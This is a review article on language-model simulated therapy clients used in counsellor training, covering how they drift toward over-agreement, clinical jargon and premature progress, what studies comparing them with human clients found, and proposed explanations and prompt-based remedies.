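# Simulated therapy clients for counsellor training: how language models drift from realistic behaviour, and how well prompt guidelines correct them

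## What a simulated client is and what can go wrong

A simulated client is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, instructed to play a person seeking counselling. A trainee counsellor types or speaks to it as they would to a client, and it answers in character. Researchers have built many simulated clients in the past few years, and a recurring complaint is that they are too easy to counsel. They agree with whatever the counsellor suggests, explain their own troubles in a professional's vocabulary, and say they feel better before the session is over. Drift means any such departure from how real clients behave, whether it appears in the first turn or builds up over a session. The usual remedy is to add guidelines to the model's instructions, which are written rules about how the client should speak or react, but it is unclear how well they work. Most published tests used models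 from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer models may behave differently.

### Practising on peers and actors

Cabrera Lozoya, Conway and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Simulated Psychotherapy Client Interactions*, warn that vulnerable people may get poor care from inexperienced therapists. Cecil, Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of AI-enabled virtual patient simulation on training outcomes and insecurities*, describe insecurity and self-doubt as common in early clinical work, and add that supervised time with real patients takes a lot of staff and organisation. So training programmes have trainees practise on stand-ins first.

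In peer role-play, two trainees take turns as counsellor and client. The alternative is to practise with someone trained to play the client. *Standardized patients in psychotherapy training and clinical supervision* (Kühne, Heinze and Weck, 2020) defines a simulated patient as a trained person, such as an actor, who portrays someone with a diagnosed illness. A standardised patient gives the same portrayal every time. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, and both mean a human being. Medical schools use standardised patients widely, but psychotherapy training programmes have only recently adopted them.

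Fellow students are easy to recruit as practice clients, but they play the role unrealistically. *An AI-Driven Virtual Patient Platform (CBT Trainer) for Training Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Zhang, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) lists the known problems: students may deliberately help a classmate succeed, they know too little about psychiatric symptoms to act them out, and they avoid portraying painful emotions. An existing friendship also makes the scene feel artificial.

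Actors are more expensive than fellow students as simulated clients. *Cost-effectiveness of peer role play and standardized patients in undergraduate communication training* (Bosse, Nickel and colleagues, 2015) reports 172 hours of staff and actor time for a course with standardised patients and 112 for the same course with peers. The extra 60 hours were the actors' time in the training sessions. The 69 medical students did about equally well in the final examination, with the peer group slightly ahead. In *Peer role-play and standardised patients in communication training* (Bosse, Nickel and colleagues, 2010), students also found the two methods about equally realistic. Both papers concern talks with the parents of sick children, and severe depression is probably harder for a fellow student to portray. Other estimates of the expense differ. *Student self-reported communication skills, knowledge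 and confidence* puts standardised patients at often double the cost of traditional clinical teaching, whereas *Using standardized patients to train telephone counselors for a clinical trial* reports modest labour costs.

For many trainees, finding anyone to practise with is the harder problem. *Learning Through Simulation* (Akkurt, Maurya and Brown, 2025) describes an online programme whose students get live practice only in one online skills class and a five-day residency. A trainee in the study by Zhang and colleagues felt it was unfair to keep asking friends and family for 45 minutes of their free time.

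A language model is available at any hour, can play the same case repeatedly, and leaves a transcript for the supervisor. In *PatientHub* (Sabour, Ng and Huang, 2026), three published simulators running on GPT-4o cost on average only 5 to 11 US cents for a session of up to 15 turns.

### How a simulated client is built

A basic simulated client has three parts: a client profile, which describes the person's life, problems and manner; instructions on how to play the part; and the conversation so far. A program joins these into one prompt, from which a language model writes the client's next reply. The program then adds that reply and the counsellor's next remark to the conversation and sends the whole prompt back to the model. In this design, the model has no other memory of the session.

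The prompt can be very short. Akkurt and colleagues gave trainees a few lines to paste into ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o. With these lines, trainees asked the model to play Omar, a 22-year-old first-generation college student with racing thoughts and poor sleep, who feels pressure to succeed and doubts that he belongs at college. The prompt didn't describe how Omar talks, what he would rather not discuss, or how he takes advice, so the model had to fill in those details. Trainees found the client's replies overly agreeable.

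*CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) uses a fuller prompt, with seven rules between the profile and the dialogue history. Several rules directly target drift. The client should reveal its background gradually, not all in the first reply, and should not show professional knowledge or analyse itself as a counsellor would. It may be hesitant, brief, confused or resistant. Other rules keep the story consistent by letting the model invent small details but no major new events. The rest are technical, such as the instruction to write only the client's words.

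A long session can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. For Client101, a pair of simulated clients running on GPT-4, Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues stored the earlier messages in a database and used a summariser to condense them. This preserves the facts of the client's story but may not preserve the client's reluctance, since a summary can easily drop pauses and half-answers.

Some designs use more than a prompt. One addition is a state module, a separate program that tracks how open or trusting the client is and sets what the model may say next. *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026), for instance, keeps a running trust score and gives the model a painful memory only when the score is high enough. Such additions are now common. Of the 16 simulators in the PatientHub software, seven rely on a single prompted model, eight divide the work among several, and one, Eeyore,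 is a model retrained to portray depression.

### Live role-play and written sessions

In live role-play, the model plays only the client and answers turn by turn, which is what a trainee needs. In a written session, a model generates both the counsellor's and the client's side of the dialogue. Researchers produce written sessions in bulk, largely to train counselling chatbots, because privacy rules limit access to real transcripts. In *Graph2Counsel*, Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 760 sessions of about 40 turns each, based on 76 diagrams of how a patient's thoughts, emotions and behaviour affect one another. The diagrams were drawn from real therapy transcripts. Much of the evidence on guidelines comes from written sessions and may not apply to live practice.

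One reason for caution comes from a study outside counselling, *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B to simulate everyday social scenes, such as haggling over a price or looking for a mutual friend. In one version, a single model wrote the whole scene and had access to both characters' goals and secrets. In another, two models each played one character and had access only to that character's goals and secrets. In a third, two models again played one character each, but both could see the other's goals and secrets. GPT-4 then acted as an LLM judge (a language model that scores transcripts in place of human raters) and scored how fully the characters reached their goals.

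The scripts scored well above the scenes between two players who knew only their own side. When the players could see each other's goals, they scored as well as the scripts on cooperative tasks, but not on bargaining tasks. Scripted bargainers always reached a deal, while separate players tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. Human raters also found the scripts more natural. The separate players were wordy, and asking them to be brief did not easily fix this.

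When one model writes both parts of a counselling session, it can place the client's hesitation exactly where the counsellor will handle it well. A model playing only the client cannot plan the counsellor's replies, and a human counsellor may push too hard, ramble or fall silent. A guideline that produces a believable script could therefore fail in live use. The haggling result points in the other direction. The scripts, not the live conversations, always ended in agreement, so written sessions might overstate how readily a live client gives in. Zhou and colleagues tested neither counselling nor recent models, so their results justify checking live sessions separately but do not show how large the difference would be.

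In a halfway arrangement, a second model plays the counsellor turn by turn. The simulated client responds live, but the counsellor is unusually well behaved. In the PATIENTACT tests, the counsellor model was instructed not to teach techniques or push for a resolution, both of which trainees do.

### Some counselling terms

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) works on the link between situations, thoughts and feelings. The counsellor helps the client separate what happened from how they interpreted it, weigh the evidence for that interpretation, and find a more balanced one. A common tool is the reframe, in which the counsellor offers a different way to see a situation. Motivational interviewing is a style for people who are ambivalent about changing, for example about their drinking. The counsellor asks open questions and reflects the answers back, so that the client voices their own reasons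 for change.

Clients often resist counselling, meaning they are reluctant to disclose, agree or change. Sabour and colleagues build PATIENTACT on a 1989 classification by Akira Otani, which sorts resistance by quantity (the client says very little), content (the client changes the subject) and style (for example, the client becomes defensive). A client who always resists would be as unrealistic as one who always agrees, and Sabour and colleagues object to simulators with a fixed "resistant" setting because such a client resists both empathic and dismissive counsellors.

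### Three kinds of drift

Over-agreement means accepting the counsellor's suggestions and interpretations more readily than real clients do. Clinical fluency means describing one's problems with professional terms or insight that a lay client would rarely have. Fast progression means disclosing, gaining insight or resolving the problem too early in a session.

An invented example shows all of them. In a first session, a client says that her manager criticised a report and that she must be bad at her job. The counsellor offers a reframe: "I wonder if he might just have wanted that one section changed."

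A drifting client answers, "That's such a helpful way to see it. I think I was catastrophising. My father only praised me when I came first, so criticism sets off my core belief that I'm worthless. Next time I'll look at the evidence. I feel lighter already."

A plausible client answers: "Maybe. It didn't sound like one section, the way he said it. Anyway, I've got to redo the whole thing by Friday."

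The drifting client accepts the reframe at once and thanks the counsellor for it. "Catastrophising" and "core belief" are terms from CBT, and few people could trace a reaction to their childhood so neatly. The reply also moves from a painful memory to insight, a plan and relief in a single turn. The plausible client half accepts the reframe, disputes a detail and changes the subject. The counsellor then has to decide how to respond, and could ask how the manager said it, discuss Friday's deadline with her, or let the reframe go.

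An over-agreeing client gives a trainee no practice in handling resistance. Worse, the client responds as warmly to a clumsy reframe as to a good one, so the trainee cannot judge a reframe by the client's reaction.

When a simulated client describes its problems with clinical fluency, the trainee doesn't have to draw out a vague account. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Words Caught in the Heart*, point out that people may feel distress before they can explain it, and that an unusually articulate client makes a concern easier to identify and explore than it would be in practice. Their example is someone who habitually belittles their own achievements. Such a client might say only that praise makes them uncomfortable, and the counsellor would have to find the pattern behind the remark.

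When a simulated client progresses too fast, the trainee gets poor practice at pacing, one of the 12 skills on the Cognitive Therapy Scale-Revised, a standard scale for accrediting CBT therapists. If the client offers the childhood memory in the first few minutes, the trainee never has to judge when to ask for it or whether to leave it for another week. Course tutors who tried an early version of CBT Trainer, Zhang and colleagues' platform, noticed that the clients gave too much information too quickly. The developers made the replies shorter and less detailed, but one trainee in the later pilot still called the clients "too willing to engage". Trainees can still learn to manage session time with such a client, and one did so by checking how long each part of an assessment had taken.

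The three often appear together, but they can occur separately. For example, a client can agree with everything in plain words, or argue back in textbook language. One agreeable reply does not prove drift, because some real clients are articulate and eager to cooperate. Such replies are a problem when they are too common across simulated clients. The models also produce too little variety. *The Average Patient* (2026) reports that simulated patients answer symptom questions at the level typical of their condition and severity, so they differ less from one another than real patients do.

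Drift is therefore a matter of judgement, which researchers often leave to an LLM. In the PATIENTACT tests, GPT-5.4 and annotators with a background in psychology rated clients running on GPT-4o for five qualities, including the pace of disclosure and the authenticity of resistance. The correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones ranged from 0.09 to 0.37, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. When Sabour and colleagues removed the step that chooses the client's emotional reaction and behaviour before each reply, the LLM judge's scores rose and the human scores fell on all five qualities. They suspect that the judge gives higher scores to the default style of its own model family, which includes GPT-4o. If so, a high score from such a judge is weak evidence that a guideline has worked.

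## Transcripts of simulated and human clients compared

Simulated clients can seem convincing when judged only by what they talk about. In *Do Artificial Intelligence Clients Speak Like Human Clients?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 play 12 fictional clients in voice sessions and analysed the content of what it said. They found realistic accounts of the clients' concerns and emotions, with details that suited their cultural backgrounds. But a client can describe a believable worry and still bring it up too soon, or accept advice too easily. To detect this, researchers have to compare simulated sessions with human clients' sessions and count the differences.

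### Fellow students and Mixtral 8x7B as clients

*Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2025) compares German-language practice chats with human and simulated clients. In 64 chats, social work students learning online counselling practised with a fellow student, who chose a case study and played the client. In another 74, students practised with Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B model, which played clients from the same case studies. Chats averaged 38 messages with a student client and 39 with the model.

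The model's prompt came from VirCo, a practice platform. Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2025) had already found VirCo's replies coherent and true to the client's persona in *An AI-Based Virtual Client for Educational Role-Playing*, though VirCo then ran on a different model. Such replies can still drift from realistic behaviour, so the newer study looked at what clients used their sentences for.

Rudolph and colleagues sorted the sentences with GeCCo, a category system for online counselling named after the German E-Counselling Conversation Dataset. GeCCo has five layers, from a very broad top layer to a bottom layer with 28 narrow categories for the client and 40 for the counsellor. They used the third layer, which has eight client categories and eleven counsellor categories. A classifier built on GBERT, a German language model, assigned each sentence to one category. The table gives the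 main results.

| Share of the speaker's sentences | Student as client | Mixtral 8x7B as client |
|---|---|---|
| Client: clarifying the problem | 59.07% | 45.47% |
| Client: problem-solving | 10.67% | 17.63% |
| Client: closing formalities | 5.95% | 11.95% |
| Counsellor: moderation | 23.20% | 12.17% |
| Counsellor: factual reflection | 26.07% | 36.37% |
| Counsellor: problem-solving | 17.62% | 18.58% |

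The students playing clients wrote between five and six sentences exploring the problem for every sentence about solving it, while the Mixtral clients wrote fewer than three. Rudolph and colleagues attribute this to how readily the model reveals the problems described in its prompt, which lets the conversation turn to solutions sooner.

Goodbyes also made up twice as large a share of the Mixtral clients' sentences as of the students', which leaves a smaller share for everything else. But this accounts for only a small part of the gap. Without closing formalities, problem clarification would still make up 63% of the students' sentences and 52% of the model's, and problem-solving would make up 11% and 20%.

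The researchers cut each chat into ten equal parts to see how it developed. Both kinds of client mostly clarified the problem at the start. The students did this a lot early on and then gradually less, whereas the Mixtral clients stated the problem at once and elaborated less. In the second half, clients talked more about solutions and resources they could draw on, especially the simulated clients. Closing formalities rose sharply in the last tenth.

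This is a mild form of fast progression. The Mixtral clients still spent more sentences on the problem than on anything else, but they moved on from it earlier and explored it less than the human clients did.

### What the trainees did differently

The counsellors also behaved differently. Moderation, which means steering and structuring the conversation, fell by almost half when the client was a model. In the chats with fellow students, for example, counsellors told the client that the session lasts 60 minutes and suggested taking turns writing. Factual reflection, in which the counsellor takes up and clarifies factual details, rose by about ten percentage points. It peaked early in the chats with Mixtral and then declined, but stayed fairly steady with student clients.

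Trainees asked detailed follow-up questions mainly in the chats with fellow students, such as how a certain person had joined the client's circle of friends, or what things were like when the client argued less. More factual reflection therefore did not go together with deeper questions. Trainees also moderated more towards the end of a session, most clearly with student clients.

For a training tool, these figures may matter more than the client's own, because a practice session is meant to get the trainee to do certain things, and here the trainees did about half as much steering. Someone who practised only with such a client could become quick at sorting out facts but remain unprepared for a client who wanders off topic, circles back or keeps asking what the session is for. Rudolph and colleagues see the model's directness as useful early in training, when students need repetition, and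 recommend combining it with human practice.

Some of the missing moderation probably does not matter. The program waits for each message, so trainees do not need to agree with it on taking turns, and they have little reason to tell it how long the chat will last. The practice platform also did not allow emojis, which the researchers think may have affected moderation.

It is also hard to say how much of the change the model caused. Some of the students who practised on Mixtral came from a different programme at a partner university, where they may have learned to counsel differently. Trainees also influence how the client responds, so those who ask mainly for facts will get more factual replies.

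### How far these figures can be trusted

Rudolph and colleagues tested only Mixtral 8x7B, a small model from 2023, which they ran in a compressed form to get fast replies. The figures therefore describe one simulated client built on an old model and cannot be generalised to the models of late 2026.

The classifier labelled these chats, and no one annotated them by hand. GPT-4 wrote part of the classifier's training data, so it may handle a model's tidy sentences differently from a student's hurried ones. The paper calls several differences significant but reports no statistical test. With 64 chats in one set and 74 in the other, a few unusually long ones could shift the percentages.

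The biggest limitation is that the human clients were students playing a part, with the usual weaknesses of peer role-play. If student clients are too cooperative, real clients may differ from Mixtral more than the table shows. On some measures they may differ less, since many real clients arrive wanting advice.

### Pace compared with other human clients

*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated clients with real smokers who had chatted online with a motivational interviewing chatbot. From the smokers' transcripts, the researchers drew up 83 client profiles, each listing a smoker's background, reasons to quit, obstacles and possible next steps. GPT-5.2 then played each client opposite the same chatbot, with the whole profile in its prompt. This is a better comparison than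 Rudolph and colleagues could arrange, because the human and simulated clients shared both a life story and a counsellor.

Within the first few turns, the simulated clients revealed as much as 20% of the reasons, obstacles and next steps in their profiles, even though their instructions limited them to one sentence per turn. The real smokers revealed far less in that time. GPT-5.2 is about two years newer than Mixtral 8x7B, so early disclosure does not occur just in old, small models.

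Zhu and colleagues also had an LLM judge look for invented facts, which it found in 55% of the simulated clients' turns and 7% of the smokers'. The comparison is less fair than it looks because the judge checked the smokers against profiles based on their own words, so their turns were unlikely to be flagged. When asked about something its profile left out, the model had to make something up or dodge the question.

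Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *PSI-Bench*, looked at how quickly clients with depression change during a conversation. They tested seven models in two simulator designs, one of which lets counsellors turn their feedback into rules for the client. The human side consisted of conversations about depression that actors and crowd workers had produced, so again these were not therapy clients. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted each client message into one of four groups:

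- problem, where the client tells a stuck, repetitive story with little reflection
- transition, where the client begins to examine their thoughts and feelings
- change, where the client shows a new understanding or a clear emotional shift
- filler, such as a short procedural reply

Over 40% of the human clients were at the problem stage throughout the first 16 turns, while the simulated clients moved away from it by about the third. The simulated clients' mood also turned from negative to positive within a few messages. At any turn, 30 to 50% of the human clients wrote something emotionally neutral, but the simulated clients almost never did after the opening.

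This gap is much larger than the one Rudolph and colleagues found. Part of it may come from the counsellors, since the simulated clients talked to a language model and the clients in the reference conversations did not. Hoang and colleagues got consistent results with a second counsellor model, but they did not try human counsellors. The labels look reasonable. Twenty mental health professionals also labelled messages, and the model's labels matched their majority verdict on the stage in 80% of cases, although the professionals agreed only moderately with one another.

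In both designs, clients running on gpt-oss-120b resembled the human clients less than those running on the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Hoang and colleagues suspect that stronger models write replies that are too coherent and self-aware. If they are right, replacing Mixtral with a more capable model would not be enough to slow the client down.

*Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 58 real CBT sessions, transcribed from public video sites, with 580 sessions from CACTUS, a large collection of model-written scripts. The study scored the emotional tone of words throughout each session. After a swing in how pleasant or unpleasant their language was, the scripted clients returned to their usual level faster than the real ones in all ten samples of scripts. Scripted and real counsellors recovered at similar speeds, so the scripted clients were less realistic than the scripted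 counsellors on this measure.

However, the measure scores words one at a time, so "I'm not happy" counts partly as a happy remark. It also can't distinguish a client gaining insight from one changing the subject. Because one model wrote both speakers' lines, the result may not hold for live role-play.

### Length, style and clinical fluency

Verbosity is the easiest difference to measure, but the results conflict. In the PSI-Bench comparison, human clients averaged 18 words a message, while simulated ones averaged between 64 and 319, depending on the model and design. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. It compared 200 real sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment in which people with post-traumatic stress disorder revisit the traumatic memory in detail, with 200 scripts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across both speakers, utterances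 averaged 69 words in the real sessions and 23 in the scripts.

The two findings are compatible because people type short messages in a chat, but a client recounting a trauma aloud may talk for several minutes. In both cases, the length of the models' responses did not suit the situation. The scripts' utterances also varied far too little in length, with a standard deviation of 19 words against 136 in the real sessions, even though readability scores were nearly identical.

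BN and colleagues conclude that the scripts match real sessions on measures such as emotional engagement and the handling of avoidance. This seems to be a mistake, because they took very low p-values from a test for differences as evidence of agreement. Those values indicate that the scripts and the real sessions differ on these measures.

An older study asked whether a simulated client can pick up one particular person's way of talking. In ClientCAST, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*, built to evaluate AI therapists, models imitated the clients in 300 transcripts of counselling videos. Each model received a profile of the client and the original transcript, with instructions to learn the client's tone and then hold a new session. The researchers used two measures of similarity:

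- Vocabulary overlap is the number of different words that the real and simulated clients share, divided by the size of the smaller of their two vocabularies. It ranged from 29% for Mixtral 8x7B to 45% for Llama 3-70B.
- Language Style Matching compares how often two speakers use function words such as pronouns and articles, with 1 as a perfect match. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3-70B scored 0.89 against the person they were imitating, Mixtral 0.81 and GPT-3.5 0.80.

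The overlap figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much of their own vocabulary a real person repeats from one session to the next. The style scores do have a baseline, which is the 0.85 match between two different human clients. Mixtral and GPT-3.5 were therefore less like the person they were copying than one human client was like another, and the two best models scored only slightly above the baseline. Mixtral's clients also resembled one another (0.85) more than they resembled the people they were supposed to be.

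These simulations all had the original session in the prompt, which a training tool would rarely have. Xiao and colleagues have since extended the idea with Pandora, a simulator that plans how the client says things in a separate step. It chooses wording, hedging and length based on patterns in the client's past utterances.

Neither ClientCAST measure detects a client's fluency in clinical language. A client can use pronouns at an ordinary rate while explaining their "core beliefs", and an overlap percentage doesn't show which words the two clients didn't share. The GeCCo categories don't detect it either, since "I always think I'm useless" and "I have a core belief of worthlessness" would presumably both count as clarifying the problem.

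The nearest thing to evidence on clinical fluency comes from the PSI-Bench study, in which professionals compared pairs of simulated conversations and explained their choices. They criticised the less realistic ones as too polished and too self-reflective, with sophisticated vocabulary and little hesitation, and said that real clients often struggle to put things into words early on. These are expert impressions, and measuring the size of the difference would require counting clinical terms in human and simulated speech.

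Simulated clients also vary too little as a group. In PSI-Bench, almost all the simulators used a wider vocabulary than the human clients but varied less from one client to the next. Clients in the CACTUS scripts followed slightly similar emotional paths, measured by how pleasant their language was (average correlation between clients 0.22), while real clients' paths were essentially unrelated (0.02). *The Average Patient* reports 1.5 to 11 times less variation in questionnaire answers among patients simulated by 17 models than among real respondents with the same total score. A trainee who practises with ten simulated clients may therefore see much less variety than they would with ten real ones.

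### Agreement is harder to count

The comparison by Rudolph and colleagues provides little evidence about over-agreement, because no client category on GeCCo's third layer separates accepting a suggestion from rejecting it. A client who writes "I could try that" and one who writes "I tried that, it didn't work" may both be coded as problem-solving, so the model's higher share in that category can't be read as compliance. When the researchers mapped sentences by similarity, they noticed that Mixtral tended to express agreement inside longer sentences, whereas the students more often gave a short yes, but this doesn't show how often either agreed.

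ClientCAST extracted a profile from each new session and compared it with the original. Symptoms generally carried over better than personality traits. Resistance towards the therapist was one of the less consistent traits, but a mismatch can mean either too much resistance or too little.

Zhu and colleagues have the most telling result because they varied the counsellor. Besides the ordinary motivational interviewing chatbot, they built one that argued with clients and pressed them to change, which counsellors using this method are supposed to avoid. GPT-5.2 clients with a full profile committed to changing their smoking in 94% of sessions with the ordinary chatbot and 89% with the confrontational one. No real smokers talked to the confrontational chatbot, so the 89% can't be compared with a human rate. Still, a trainee could badger such a client for a whole session and think it had gone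 well.

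## Explanations for the drift

Researchers have offered five main explanations for this drift, often while introducing a new simulator and without an experiment to separate the causes. It matters which explanations are right because the causes need different remedies. For instance, a rule against jargon will not help for long if the model follows the rules in its prompt less closely after ten replies.

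### Training as a helpful assistant

After a language model learns to predict text, its developer trains it further to act as an assistant, rewarding answers that people find helpful. Playing a resistant client requires nearly the opposite behaviour. *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) blames assistant training for simulated clients that comply too readily. *Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) agrees, and adds that training data contains few examples of real resistance because privacy rules and careful selection keep difficult sessions out of public datasets.

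If this explanation is right, simulated clients should agree too readily from the first turn, whatever their profiles contain, and should continue to do so when the prompt asks for a difficult client. Sessions would also progress quickly, because a client who accepts every suggestion soon has a plan.

Yang and colleagues came close to testing this. They had GPT-3.5 play both the counsellor and 86 clients drawn from filmed demonstrations of motivational interviewing. One prompt named only the client's problem, such as drinking, while another gave a full profile. GPT-4 rated how receptive each client was to the counsellor, from 1 to 5, and the researchers recorded when the client became motivated to change.

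| Client | Average receptivity | Motivated by turn 20 | Average turn at which motivation appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, problem only | 4.42 | 100% | 7 |
| GPT-3.5, full profile | 4.12 | 96% | 10 |
| Person in the filmed session | 3.27 | 48% | 28 |

The simulated client was most agreeable when the prompt contained the least information about the client, which suggests that the model agrees by default. Some of the gap between simulated and filmed clients may come from the counsellors, who were human in the films. A receptivity setting in the prompt made little difference. When experts rated simulated sessions for four clients, sessions with the lowest setting scored 5.0, the same as those with the highest.

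In later tests by Liu and colleagues, the design of the simulator had more effect. Clients whose prompt did not ask for resistance cooperated in 88% of their turns, compared with 62% for clients from Yang and colleagues' simulator set to low receptivity. That simulator also chooses the client's next action in a separate step, so the low-receptivity setting may not explain the whole difference.

None of this shows that assistant training causes the default behaviour. The model could also have learned it from ordinary text, where people who ask for advice often thank whoever gives it. A clean test would compare how the same model plays a client before and after assistant training, but nobody appears to have published one.

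*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity over conversations of up to 15 turns and found that the models stayed close to their usual assistant character when coding or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations, where a simulated user worked through emotional problems. Although the models were playing the helper rather than the client, the result suggests that they keep to the assistant character less in emotional conversations than this explanation assumes.

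### The whole profile in the prompt

Simulated clients may disclose too early because everything in the prompt, from a job title to a brother's suicide, is equally available for the next reply. People, by contrast, avoid some memories and don't think others are worth mentioning. Yang and colleagues noticed that simulators without a separate step for choosing information put more of the profile into a single utterance. This equal availability would not explain over-agreement, and their figures support that view, since simulated clients with a full profile were slightly less receptive than those with almost none.

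*Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) shows when simulated clients disclose sensitive material. Twenty clinicians and trainees held 80 sessions with clients running on GPT-4o-mini. The standard client had its whole story in the prompt at every turn, including the most sensitive parts. Its disclosure started at about 1.7 on a scale from 1 (guarded) to 3 (sharing sensitive material) and stayed there. The Adaptive Virtual Patient had a state module that released sensitive topics only after the trainee had shown enough empathy and curiosity. Its disclosure rose from about 1.0 at the start to about 2.0 four-fifths of the way through the session.

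The comparison does not show the effect of the profile alone, because the adaptive client also had instructions on how guarded to be and the standard client had none. When the researchers replayed recorded sessions with an instruction to open up gradually, the standard client still disclosed more than the adaptive one. A cleaner test would keep the instructions the same and withhold only parts of the profile, as Sabour and colleagues do with painful memories in PATIENTACT.

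A detailed profile may make a simulated client too forthcoming, but it also makes the client more individual. Without those details, the model fills the gaps with whatever is typical. For *The Average Patient*, researchers interviewed simulated patients that had only a severity label, such as moderate depression. In at least 97.5% of these interviews, the patient appeared to have all eight main symptoms of depression other than suicidal thoughts. Among real people with the same total scores, between 49% and 85% reported all eight. Giving the model a real person's symptoms restored half to two thirds of the natural variation.

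### Profiles in clinical language

Many client profiles read like case notes. PATIENT-Ψ, a simulator based on CBT, gives the model a profile with headings such as "core beliefs", "automatic thoughts" and "coping strategies". Liu and colleagues sort their clients' histories into presenting, predisposing, precipitating, perpetuating and protective factors. Models readily reuse words from their prompts, so a client built this way might mention its "coping strategies" where a real person would talk about going for long drives.

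This explanation mainly predicts clinical fluency. It could also account for some early insight, because a profile that connects a harsh father to a present fear of criticism already contains the link the client is supposed to discover in counselling.

The wording can turn clinical before any dialogue is written. In Graph2Counsel, a language model expands a diagram of each client into a profile, and the diagrams contain phrases such as "tendency to ruminate on negative thoughts". Mandal and colleagues checked 100 of these profiles by hand, separately from the dialogues, and one of their two criteria was how believable and human-like each profile seemed.

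Other designers also seem to expect the problem. The PATIENT-Ψ prompt, as Liu and colleagues reproduce it, includes a warning not to refer to the model's diagram directly, because a real client would not think in those terms. The prompt for AnnaAgent, another simulator, specifies vague, everyday descriptions of symptoms and no clinical terms. Yet there seems to be no published experiment comparing how many clinical terms the client uses when the same profile is written in clinical language and in plain language.

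The closest evidence is weak, but it goes against the idea that clinical headings in the prompt cause the drift. Hoang and colleagues compared PATIENT-Ψ, which uses such headings, with Roleplay-doh, which turns counsellors' feedback into rules. PATIENT-Ψ came closer to the human conversations with six of the seven models and nearly tied with Roleplay-doh on the seventh, so the headings did not put it at an overall disadvantage. But the benchmark doesn't measure how often clients use clinical terms, and the Roleplay-doh clients also had structured psychological profiles.

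### No lasting record, and fading instructions

A model that runs on a prompt alone must infer the client's trust and mood from the transcript before every reply. The client may therefore be wary in one reply and confiding in the next, even if the counsellor has done nothing to earn that trust. The client may also respond equally well to good and bad counselling.

The sessions with the Adaptive Virtual Patient give this some support. The standard client's openness had no clear link to the trainee's empathy or exploratory questions, while the adaptive client opened up after exploratory questions but not after empathy. However, having the whole profile in the prompt could explain the result just as well, because the standard client started out so open that it had less left to reveal.

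A related explanation is that instructions given at the start have less effect as the conversation grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, demonstrated this on models that are now old. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different instructions. For example, one was told always to reply in French and the other always to be joyful. They then went back to each of the eight rounds, replaced the other speaker's message with a test question, and used a program to score how well the reply followed the instruction.

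LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 both drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and LLaMA2-chat-70B began to follow the instruction given to the other speaker. In counselling, a similar drift could make a simulated client clinically fluent as it gradually picks up the counsellor's way of talking.

Li and colleagues suggested a mechanism they called attention decay. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier word in the conversation when it generates the next one. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention going to the initial instructions dropped from one turn to the next. Adherence to the instructions also declined in this kind of conversation, but this does not show that one decline caused the other.

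Later models still drift. In *Persistent Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, play fictional characters such as HAL 9000 for more than 100 rounds. As the conversations went on, the models stayed in character less well and answered more as they would without an assigned character. The conversations fitted within the amount of text each model could take in, so the models still had their instructions. The models drifted more when users set tasks than when users asked the characters about themselves. A counselling session contains some of both, since the counsellor asks about the client's life but may also ask the client to weigh evidence or make a plan.

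This finding connects fading instructions with assistant training. If the model returns to its default behaviour as the instructions lose influence, and assistant training has made that default cooperative, a client who starts out resistant will become more agreeable over time.

The newest test also comes from outside therapy. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 play students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, the same four models rated the symptoms visible in the latest messages on a scale from 0 to 54. With no intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, and about 8 points of that drop occurred by turn 8.

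The researchers then tried several kinds of reminder, starting after that early drop:

- Repeating the student's full description slowed the remaining decline by 35 to 38%.
- A two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22 to 27%.
- Corrections written for the occasion slowed it by 87%. For these, another model received ratings of which symptoms had become too weak or too strong and told the student what to change.

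None of the reminders stopped the decline. A simulated therapy client that lost its symptoms this way would appear to be recovering even if the counsellor had done little. But Leins and colleagues did not compare the simulations with real students, who might also show fewer symptoms as the conversation moved to other subjects.

Fading instructions cannot explain unrealistic behaviour at the start of a session. The standard client in the GPT-4o-mini study was open from the beginning, and Hoang and colleagues' clients had left the problem stage by about the third turn. Fading probably makes drift worse later, after something else has started it.

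### One model writing both speakers

When one model writes a whole session, it can fit the client's reactions to the counsellor's next move. Mandal and colleagues' prompts also included the counselling strategies that the session should use. This would explain why clients in scripts agree too readily and reach insights at convenient moments. If so, both should happen less when separate models play the client and the counsellor.

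The bargaining scenes by Zhou and colleagues fit that prediction, since only the scripts always ended in a deal. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with counselling sessions. Mandal and colleagues tried several prompting methods, including one in which a second model criticised the draft, but a single model always wrote both speakers' lines.

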